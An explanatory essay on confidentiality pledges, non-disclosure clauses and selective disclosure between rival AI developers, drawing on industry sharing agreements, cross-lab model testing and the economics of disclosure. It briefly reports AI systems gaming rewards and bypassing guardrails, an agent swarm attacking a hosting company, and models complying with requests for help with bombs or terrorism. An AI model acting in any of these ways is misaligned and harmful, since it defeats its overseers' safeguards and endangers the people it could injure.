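# Confidentiality pledges and selective disclosure between rivals negotiating over dangerous technologies

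## What rivals share, and the promises they share it under

Rival developers of a dangerous technology, like rival governments, sometimes learn of a hazard that the other side ought to know about but that they would rather keep to themselves. When they do share it, they usually ask for a confidentiality pledge, which is a promise, legally binding or not, to limit who learns the information and what the recipients use it for. The pledge protects a sensitive finding, meaning a result, flaw or incident whose release could help an attacker, help a competitor or embarrass its holder. Nuclear physicists, arms inspectors and software security researchers used such pledges long before artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories did. The laboratories, and lately the American and Chinese governments, are now working out their own.

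### A warning that is also a tip

In an invented case, laboratory A trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. Its researchers change how the rewards work, and the model's scores in chemistry and biology rise. A safety test then shows that the new model can guide a novice through steps towards a biological weapon, steps that the previous model got wrong. Laboratory A has not released the model. Its researchers suspect, from a conference talk and a few job advertisements, that laboratory B, a competitor, is about to make the same change. Laboratory A must decide whether to tell B.

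Real laboratories have come close to this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the news site Axios described worries inside the two companies in November 2026 about reinforcement learning itself, which can teach advanced systems to game their rewards and bypass guardrails.

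If A discloses the capability, B can test for it early and build safeguards before it goes further. A benefits too, because a disaster at B would bring regulators and public anger down on every developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reasoned similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he urged every frontier company to act as if this one had been its own.

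The warning also gives B useful technical information. Once A says which change produced the capability, B knows that the change works, and the same change made A's model better at chemistry in general. B saves months of experiments and learns how far along A is. B could also take the disclosure to a regulator, a court or a reporter. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists similar concerns: regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. The Forum is the industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information, so it has some experience of what discourages its members from sharing.

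B also takes risks by listening. Once it has heard the warning, it can no longer plead ignorance if its own model does harm. If its researchers had already found the method, they may later struggle to prove that they did not take it from A. B also has no easy way to tell an honest warning from a ruse to slow it down.

A could publish its finding instead of sharing it privately. Anthropic has long relied on publication for safety methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that other companies can adopt technical safety innovations once they are public, and will feel pressure to match responsible practice. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that this approach may have little effect on rival laboratories without trust and cooperation (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival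 Labs*). Publishing A's finding would also give the recipe to B and to every would-be attacker.

### The findings and the people who hold them

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the information its members share into three kinds. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and clues about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern, which include A's discovery, are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

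Rivals also guard information that fits none of these headings well, such as measures of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of company code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that at about 0.76 models began consistently to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It adds that laboratories typically treat such data as closely guarded trade secrets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Such figures are of little use to an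 attacker. A working jailbreak is far more useful to one, though it may teach a competitor almost nothing about building a better model. Details of an incident may help neither and still embarrass the company that had it. A's finding is awkward to share because its release could help competitors, help attackers and embarrass A all at once.

The parties also include outside evaluators, who test models and check developers' safety practices, increasingly from inside the companies. CNA reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits. An evaluator with that access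 at A might well learn of the finding before A's managers had decided whom to tell.

People familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI worry embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Countermeasures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. In the case of A and B, the second measure has a drawback, because someone who worked at both would be best placed to see that B was about to repeat A's experiment.

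National agencies may learn of a danger through a voluntary briefing or an incident report. In a briefing, a developer tells an agency about a new capability or early results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Incident reporting, as the Frontier Model Forum defines it, is formal notice triggered by a specific event and usually required by law. A's managers might welcome a quiet briefing but dread a formal report of the same facts. If B is in another country, diplomats may have to pass on the warning, for instance through the incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. The diplomats will seldom be able to judge the technical claim themselves, and what began as one company's trade secret may now reveal something about a nation's capabilities.

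### Six forms of promise

The forms below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What it forbids | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding | Repeating what the other side plainly wants kept quiet; no text fixes the limits | Trust, and the next conversation |
| Chatham House Rule | Revealing who spoke, who attended or whom they work for; listeners may use and repeat the content | Invitations to later meetings |
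| Embargo | Releasing the finding before an agreed date or event | Early access next time, unless a contract adds more |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Giving the information to outsiders, or using it beyond the purposes the contract lists | Damages or a court order |
| Government classification | Giving the information to anyone who lacks a clearance and a need to know it | Dismissal, loss of clearance, prison |
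| Treaty confidentiality rules | Releasing what states declare or inspectors see, except as the treaty allows | Discipline for inspectors, a dispute between states |

The ranking follows formality, which is an imperfect guide to how strong a promise is. An official who passes on a classified file can go to prison, while a government that misuses what it learned under a treaty may face little more than protest.

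More important for A, the forms restrict different things. The Chatham House Rule conceals who said something but lets listeners use what they heard. B's engineer could hear A's warning at a workshop and immediately start copying the method without breaking the rule. An embargo restricts when information may be released. That suits a software flaw that somebody can repair, because the secret is much less dangerous after the repair, but there is no date when A's finding will become similarly safer to release. A most wants a limit on permitted use, meaning the purposes for which a recipient may use shared information. Under such a limit, B may test its own models for the capability but may not use the method to train a stronger one. The non-disclosure agreement is the first form in the table that ordinarily contains this kind of limit.

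AI developers already use several of these forms side by side. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing coordination on safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. That looks like an informal understanding at most. *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, from the Greek outlet Newsbeast, noted at the time that the companies had published no joint text on the scope, duration or aims of the talks and had not announced whether they would exchange safety test results. The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 is also voluntary, but it includes a written list of permitted uses. Evaluators work under contracts, and one that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential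 information without the company's consent, The Indian Express reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a legally binding agreement to probe each other's models for vulnerabilities, under which neither would retain the other's data. Accounts differ on how far they got. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the negotiations as under way, while the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, says in its headline only that the companies came near to a deal. Either way, the agreement would not have solved A's problem, because A's dangerous model is still unreleased. The agreement would cover commercial models and exclude unreleased ones, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language news item *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

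### Secrets, leaks and thefts

Writers on this subject often use half a dozen words as if they were interchangeable. The case of A and B separates them.

As long as A tells nobody outside about the finding, it is keeping a secret. Nobody outside has promised anything, so there is no pledge between rivals to break. Confidentiality begins when A tells B's head of safety under a non-disclosure agreement and she shares the finding only with people the agreement allows. A's disclosure is selective if what it tells her is true but incomplete. A might explain that the new rewards produce the capability but omit that its own safeguards failed to contain it, or it might warn B but not a third laboratory, C.

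Suppose B's head of safety then mentions the finding to a friend at C. That is a leak, the release of pledged information to someone outside the permitted circle, even if she meant well. Whistleblowing is defined by its purpose. For example, an engineer at A who believes that managers are hiding a danger might take the test results to a regulator to expose it. Whether the law protects the engineer depends on the country and often on who receives the material. Theft does not require an insider, since someone at C could break into A's servers and copy the training notes. The thief never made a promise to A, so stricter terms in A's pledge with B would not prevent the theft.

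The categories overlap in real cases. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI systems and human control over them. Any who owed their employer confidentiality and spoke without permission were leaking. Any who spoke to warn the public of a danger were also whistleblowing, in the ordinary sense. Some may have had permission to talk. A reader cannot tell which sources fall into which category without knowing who they are and what they had signed.

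It is also unclear what counts as theft. American AI companies and officials are worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks of this kind may be simple enough to stop. It is harder to prevent a developer from buying conversations that third parties have had with a model, and the buyer may gain much of what a thief would want without breaking into anything.

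### Broken pledges and thin ones

A pledge between A and B can go wrong in two ways. B may break it by leaking A's finding or using it in a way the pledge rules out. Or A may keep the pledge but share very little, for example by telling B only that "some reward designs have given worrying results", which B must keep secret but can't act on.

The two failures call for different remedies. To guard against a breach, A can tell fewer people, mark copies so that it can trace them, and ask for penalties large enough to outweigh B's temptation, meaning B's immediate gain from breaking the pledge rather than keeping it. These measures may make A more willing to talk, but they do not show B whether A has told the whole story. B is badly placed to find out because it does not know what to ask for, and an omission leaves it no trace, whereas a leak may surface in a newspaper.

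To remedy thin sharing, either A needs less reason to fear disclosure or someone else needs to see what A left out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will rationally limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting requirements. The Forum speaks for the companies concerned, but the incentive it describes is real. Anthropic's terms with METR are an example of the second approach. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question those in public without revealing what they cover, CNA reported. An outsider who has seen the full text can therefore say that a cut looks unjustified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish, so their silence is much weaker evidence that nothing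 is missing.

A remedy for one failure can make the other worse. If A tells only one person at B, a leak is less likely, but B is also less likely to have someone with the expertise to notice a gap. If A tells everything, it loses more if B breaks its word. Evaluators and laboratories have already run into this conflict. Information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, in the report carried by The Indian Express, that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish as of 5 October 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the description of it seeking such control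 did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI replied that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text of reports.

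## What a pledge between AI developers binds them to

Suppose laboratory A decides to warn laboratory B about the reward change, and their lawyers meet to write a non-disclosure agreement before anyone describes the finding. They have seven questions to settle, and a careless answer to one can make the other answers nearly useless.

### Seven clauses

The lawyers first discuss what the agreement covers. The phrase "information about dangerous capabilities" clearly covers A's test results, but B could argue that it excludes the reward change, which is a training method. A therefore wants a broad definition, while B wants a narrow one because its researchers may later have to show that they did not misuse anything it covers.

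The next clause names the people who may see the information. "Employees of B" could mean thousands, whereas with a list of five people, A knows where to start looking if the finding leaks. The permitted-use clause limits what those five may do with the information. A clause on onward disclosure settles whether they may tell anyone outside B, such as a contractor, an investor or the company that runs B's data centres. This clause needs care because AI developers share investors. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI and has booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. If B briefs an investor of that kind, the finding could reach a third laboratory that the investor also backs.

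A single duration suits A's finding poorly, because its parts stay sensitive for different lengths of time. The reward change may lose its commercial value within months, once other laboratories discover it for themselves, but the steps towards a biological weapon stay dangerous far longer. The lawyers could set a short term for the reward change and an indefinite one for the biological steps.

Most non-disclosure agreements also make exceptions for what the recipient already knew, what it works out independently, what becomes public, and what a court or regulator compels it to hand over. B's researchers may have been about to make the same change, so B would be wise to write down and date its own plans before it hears the finding. The final clause deals with remedies, which are limited because a court can award damages or order B to stop, but cannot make the finding secret again.

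### Why the promise comes first

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic difficulty of selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Someone buying a car can inspect it first, and the seller still has the car if the buyer walks away. But someone buying information cannot judge what it is worth until he has heard it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. Sellers therefore struggle to find a buyer unless they explain the secret, which gives it away.

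In return for its warning, A wants B to promise to use the finding only for safety. If A explains the reward change first and asks for the promise afterwards, B would be giving up a useful method for a warning it already has. So A needs the promise beforehand. B then takes the risk, because it accepts limits on its own research without knowing whether the warning is important, trivial or something its staff found last month.

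The two sides can reduce that risk by disclosing in stages. A might first say only that a training change has raised a model's biological capability, then give the details once B has signed. B still learns from the first stage that such a change exists. But a hazard warning is easier to share than an ordinary trade secret, because A benefits if B takes care, whether or not B pays for the advice. A can tell anyone to test their next model for the capability, and needs the pledge mainly to protect the explanation of how its own model acquired it.

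James Anton and Dennis Yao showed one way round Arrow's problem in *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994). An inventor without a patent can sometimes reveal an idea first and still get paid, by threatening to give it to the buyer's competitor as well. For A, that would mean threatening to tell a third laboratory how to build a model that helps with biological weapons. Making this threat would be reckless, and B might well not believe it.

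### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies can also promise confidentiality long before anyone has a particular secret to share, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum did in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that it had spent the previous year working with members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies would share and draw up legal protections. The three categories of information (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern) partly solve Arrow's problem, because a member knows roughly what kinds of warning it has promised to keep confidential even though it doesn't know what the next one will contain.

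The Forum has not published the agreement, but its descriptions answer some of the seven questions. The agreement covers the three categories, and at first only member firms could take part. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans to test sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers. By May the Forum was also exploring what it might share with governments. It has not explained whether newcomers would see information shared earlier, when members expected only six firms to have access.

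The Frontier Model Forum describes the clause on permitted use in more detail than any other. Its May 2026 brief lists nine categories of use. Five are defensive: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse or odd behaviour, strengthening safeguards against known attacks, finding weaknesses in a company's own systems, and planning for incidents. Members may also use what they learn to design safety evaluations, do safety research and write internal safety policies. The ninth category is "safe development of models", which covers safety-specific development practices such as generating artificial training data to close a known gap.

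Under these headings, B could use A's warning to write a biology test, add a filter and train its model to refuse the relevant questions, but it could not adopt the reward change simply to raise its chemistry scores. Other uses would be harder to classify. B's engineers might combine the new rewards with extra refusal training and describe the whole package as a safer way to develop a capable model. They would be relying on the ninth category, and A would say that they were abusing it. The Forum's published descriptions do not name anyone who would settle the dispute.

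They also do not reveal how long the duty lasts, what exceptions it has or what penalties a member would face for breaking it. Those penalties could be severe or limited to embarrassment and exclusion. The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member that discovers a dangerous capability appears free to say nothing. If so, the agreement mostly governs how members treat the information they receive. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may exchange, although OpenAI does not think it needs a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

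The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It said it had also used the agreement to build evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology or cybersecurity. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. The Forum was reporting on its own programme, and it gave no counts and described no case that an outsider could check.

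The examples the Forum chose also involve information that is relatively easy to share. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so the recipient can use the warning at once, and the sender loses little by giving it. The Forum has not described a case in which one member told the others about a new dangerous capability in an unreleased model, as A would have to do.

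Members seem to have found it easier to share information about outsiders. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that breaks their terms of service. OpenAI loses little by telling Anthropic that a group of accounts is harvesting answers, and both companies gain if they can block those accounts.

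American authorities estimate that such copying also costs the country's AI laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The exchange therefore shows that members can share information through the channel when they all have a commercial reason to cooperate. It is weaker evidence that they would share findings that would help one member catch up with another. The exchange is also not an obvious fit for a list of permitted uses confined to safety and security, though an attempt to extract a model's abilities could reasonably count as a threat.

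### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way of learning about each other's dangers in June and early July 2025, when each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement from Anthropic's side. The testers used public models through the ordinary developer interface (API), and each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. To avoid serious misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before releasing both reports on 27 August.

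The secrecy here worked much like a mild embargo, since both companies expected to publish. Each published unflattering results about the other's models. Anthropic's testers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who asked for help with drugs, bombs or terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, and that they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's own reasoning models. Anthropic removed dangerous details from the conversations it published, which made the report less useful to attackers than to OpenAI.

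The testers saw little more than a determined customer could have seen. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools were not compatible with it. By the publication date OpenAI had released GPT-5, which neither report covered. Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising.

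On 1 August, between the tests and the joint publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the service to "build a competing product or service". Anthropic objected that OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test rival systems to measure progress and improve safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing Wired, adds that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

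Both descriptions could be true of the same work. An engineer can compare two models' answers about self-harm to learn about safety, then run the same comparison on programming tasks to learn where her company's next product lags. Anthropic said that it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which left it to judge which comparisons qualified. It could enforce its judgment because it controlled the service and could cut off access. A has no similar way to cut off B's use of a finding once A has explained it.

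In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding contract that would have committed them more firmly to mutual testing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted on 22 September that nobody had presented the pact as complete, although, according to Wallstreetcn, the companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year. Two days later Ehsan, relying on a summary on *The AI Daily Brief*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and that the companies had then abandoned it for unknown reasons. None of these accounts reports a signature, so it is safest to treat the contract as unsigned.

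Ehsan offers his own reasons for a collapse. A company that lets a rival probe its model bears the commercial cost immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. A written warning from the rival would also become evidence if the company released the model anyway and it did harm. He quotes Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, as saying that the liability "would be enormous". This is informed guesswork about the deal, but lawyers for A and B would worry about the same things.

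| | Forum agreement, 2025 | Cross-evaluation, 2025 | Proposed testing contract, 2026 | Exchange on model copying, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Behaviour of public models | Flaws in commercial models | Attempts to copy models |
| Who learns of it | Member firms | The two companies, then the public | The two companies | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
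| Permitted use | Nine safety and security purposes | Testing and publication | Looking for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour | Detecting the copying |
| Duration | Not public | Until joint publication | Not public, but no retention of data | Not public |
| Penalty for breach | Not public | Not public | Not public, though the contract would be binding | Not public |

The proposed contract bans testers from keeping data because a tester who stores thousands of a rival's answers could train a model on them. But the tester must keep some information to have findings to report. Lawyers can order the deletion of transcripts, but it is harder to control what an engineer has learned about which kinds of question defeat the rival's safeguards, and why.

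Outside evaluators, who don't build competing models, can see far more than rival developers do. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, staff at these firms may see intermediate versions of models, source code and training data, and Apollo will examine some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the known arrangements between OpenAI and Anthropic, each company offered the other only models already on sale.

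### Knowledge that nobody can return

A typical non-disclosure agreement requires the recipient to return or destroy documents when the agreement ends. Suppose B does this scrupulously. Six months later, its engineers are choosing between three reward designs for their next model. One engineer was among the five people who heard the warning A shared "for safety only", so she knows that the second design works. She copies and reveals nothing, but she is a little sceptical about the other two designs, so the team tries the second one first.

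B has saved several months, and there is no record of a breach. Even the engineer may not know how much A's warning influenced her judgment. She could try to keep the warning from influencing B's work by leaving the room whenever rewards come up, but her colleagues would soon notice which topic she was avoiding.

Honest safety work can produce the same result. B's evaluators may want to know whether the planned change would make B's own model dangerous, and the surest test is to train a model with the change and evaluate it. Evaluation is one of the Forum's nine permitted uses. Afterward, B owns a model that is better at chemistry. A careful agreement would settle beforehand whether B must delete that model and who may see its other scores.

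The same problem arises when employees change jobs. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), an American appeals court kept a manager who had left PepsiCo for Quaker Oats out of his new role for several months. The judges did not believe he could plan Quaker's drinks business while setting aside what he knew of PepsiCo's strategy. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, have rejected that reasoning. Some technology contracts include a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without notes. If B's lawyers got such a clause into the agreement, A's limit on permitted use would have almost no effect.

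The usual reply is to separate the teams, which software companies have done successfully. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to build a substitute for the basic software of IBM's personal computer without copying it. One group studied IBM's code and wrote a description of what it did. A second group, which had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. IBM's copyright protected the code, but the second group needed only the functions.

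B could set up something similar. Its safety team would hear A's warning, build a biology test from it and run the test on every new model. The people who train the models would learn only whether each one had passed, so they would not see the details of A's method. If they later found the method themselves, B would have evidence that they had done so independently.

The separation is weaker than Phoenix's, because the dangerous part of A's finding is nearly the same fact as the valuable part. When a model fails the biology test, its trainers learn that their latest change has increased its abilities. If they submit enough variants, they can work out which change did it. If the safety team asks them to avoid a certain reward design, they learn this even more directly. B's chief executive decides both what to train and what is safe to release, and so may need to hear everything. Separate teams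 can therefore protect a recipe fairly well, but they are much less able to hide that one exists. A would be prudent to assume, when deciding what to disclose, that B's trainers will eventually learn the gist.

### What a bare promise adds

If A can neither observe misuse nor prove it, A depends partly on whether people at B keep their word when they would gain by breaking it. *Promises and Partnership* (2006), by the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, measured this in a laboratory game that anonymous pairs of students played once. The first player could end the game immediately, leaving each with $5, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. The second player stood to gain $4 by being selfish, and a first player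 who got nothing could not tell whether the partner had been selfish or the roll had been unlucky. Similarly, if B's next model were suspiciously good at chemistry, A could not tell whether B had broken its pledge.

When the players could not communicate, 44% of the second players chose to roll. When the second players could first send a message in their own words, 67% chose to roll, and the share of first players who trusted them rose from 56% to 74%. The messages made a considerable difference even though nobody enforced them or penalized lying, but a third of the second players who could write still took the $14.

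Charness and Dufwenberg suggested that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone who expects them to. Christoph Vanberg tested this against another explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). His players exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make the decision. He then gave half of the deciders a new partner and let them read what someone else had told that partner. The new partners did not know about the switch, so those who had received a promise still expected the decider to keep it.

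Among deciders who had made a promise and kept their original partner, 73% chose to roll. Among those who had made a promise and then switched partners, 54% did, and it made little difference whether the new partner had received a promise from someone else. Guilt over expectations does not fully explain this result, because someone else's promise should then have worked about as well as the decider's own. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

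That result is discouraging for an agreement between companies. B's general counsel signs it, but the person tempted to break it, perhaps two years later, is an engineer who has never met anyone from A and sees it as somebody else's promise. The wording may matter too. In a follow-up, *Bare Promises* (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced the free-form handwritten messages with a ready-made statement that the second player could choose to send, and the effect was much weaker. A standard confidentiality form is more like the ready-made statement than the handwritten message.

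Other differences could make B more or less likely than the students to keep its promise. The students played for a few dollars, while a training method could be worth a great deal to B, whose managers also answer to investors. But Charness and Dufwenberg's students never dealt with each other again, whereas B will want A's next warning and has a reputation to protect. The experiments don't show how often a company would keep such a pledge, but they do suggest a simple precaution. A can have each of B's five recipients promise confidentiality personally, in their own words, to the researchers who made the finding.

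## Selective disclosure, or telling only part of the truth

Even if all five recipients at B keep their promises, A can leave them badly informed without lying. The agreement restricts what B may do with the warning, but it might not require A to make the warning complete.

### Content, audience and timing

A can select by content, choosing which facts to pass on. It could truthfully report that its new model refused 98% of dangerous biology questions and leave out a jailbreak that got past the refusals nine times in ten. It could also keep the warning too vague for B's engineers to act on. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), the accounting theorist Ronald Dye traced selective disclosure to managers who hold both information that is costly to release and information that is not. A is in that position, so it will probably give B the test result but not the reward change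 that produced it.

Disclosure can be selective by audience, as when A gives B the full warning, gives a government agency a summary and tells laboratory C nothing. B cannot tell from its own briefing what the others were told. The recipients could find out by comparing their briefings, but the clause on onward disclosure may forbid that. A confidentiality pledge can therefore help A give different accounts to different audiences.

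A can disclose selectively through timing, by telling B everything but only after A has released its own model or repaired its own safeguards. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) pointed out that a manager deciding whether to release one piece of news must also consider what other news may soon arrive. If A's safeguards fail a test on Monday and its engineers expect a repair within a fortnight, A may prefer to wait and announce the failure and the repair together. By then, B may have spent the fortnight training a model with the same flaw. Once the warning arrives, B can at least ask when A first knew.

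### The unravelling argument

A laboratory should not be able to hide bad results simply by keeping quiet about them, for reasons two economists explained in 1981. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who know how good their products are. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he cannot misreport them.

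The argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that an inspector would give each laboratory a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that all five grades are equally likely. A listener, who could be a rival or a government, tries to estimate a laboratory's grade. The argument rests on these premises:

- Each laboratory has evidence of its grade, and the listener knows that it does, so silence cannot mean ignorance.
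- The listener can check any grade that a laboratory discloses. Otherwise a laboratory with a 1 would claim a 5, and a real 5 could not stand out.
- Disclosure costs nothing, so even a slightly better reputation is worth having.
- Every laboratory wants the listener's estimate to be as high as possible, and the listener knows this.
- The listener draws the right conclusion from silence, and the laboratories expect it to.

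If nobody disclosed anything, the listener's best estimate for every laboratory would be the average, 3. Laboratories with a 4 or a 5 would do better by disclosing, so they disclose. The silent ones now have grades of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so laboratories with a 3 disclose as well. Only the 1s and 2s remain silent, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s disclose too. The listener can now be sure that any silent laboratory has a 1. Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's account of a salesman and a buyer, the buyer ends up with an attitude of "extreme skepticism", to which the salesman's best response is full disclosure.

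In another version in Milgrom's article, the salesman reports his most favourable data and withholds the rest. A laboratory that has run fifty tests but can fit only three in a briefing could do the same. Unravelling requires the listener to be able to tell that something is missing, but B does not know how many tests A ran.

Two other premises fit rival developers badly. B can seldom check a claim about a model that A has not released. B also cannot assume that A wants to look as good as possible, because A's finding makes its model look less safe but more advanced. A might hide the finding from a regulator to look safer, and from B to look further behind. If A says nothing, it is not obvious what B should suspect.

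### When disclosure has a price

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is costless. In his model, a manager who reveals information incurs a fixed cost because the information also helps competitors.

Suppose instead that disclosure carries a penalty equivalent to 1.2 grades. A laboratory with a 2 that discloses ends up with 0.8, which is worse than the 1 that even the harshest listener would assign to silence, so it stays silent, as does a laboratory with a 1. Laboratories with a 4 or a 5 still gain by disclosing. The best choice for a laboratory with a 3 depends on what listeners expect. If they expect only 1s and 2s to be silent, they value silence at 1.5, and a 3 does better by disclosing, which leaves it with 1.8. If they expect 3s to be silent too, they value silence at 2, and a 3 does better by staying silent. Listeners know that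 a silent laboratory is holding something back, but not whether its grade is terrible or just too ordinary to be worth disclosing.

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news, but the more useful a discovery is to B, the more A loses by explaining it. A might therefore share an ordinary jailbreak and hide its most important finding of the year, in which case a listener would be badly wrong to assume that whatever A kept quiet about was mediocre.

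Adding laboratories to the conversation may not help either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied several informed parties who each decide what to reveal to one listener. Under some conditions, when concealing information is burdensome, more disclosure by one party encourages more by the others. When disclosing it is burdensome, each party reveals less if it expects the others to reveal more, and the listener can end up worse off with additional informants. If A and C both know of a hazard, and explaining it is a burden, each may hope that the other will warn B.

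### When nobody knows whether there is anything to tell

Managers also withhold information that competitors could not use. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave the example of annual earnings forecasts, whose release would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation economists draw from this work is that investors do not know whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with none.

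The same five grades show how much this protects a laboratory. Disclosure is free again, but each laboratory has evidence of its grade only half the time, and a laboratory without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Suppose that laboratories hide grades of 1 and 2 and disclose 3, 4 and 5. The listener can then hear silence for three reasons:

- The laboratory has no evidence. The probability is 0.5, and the average grade is 3.
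- It has evidence of a 1. The probability is half of one fifth, or 0.1.
- It has evidence of a 2. The probability is again 0.1.

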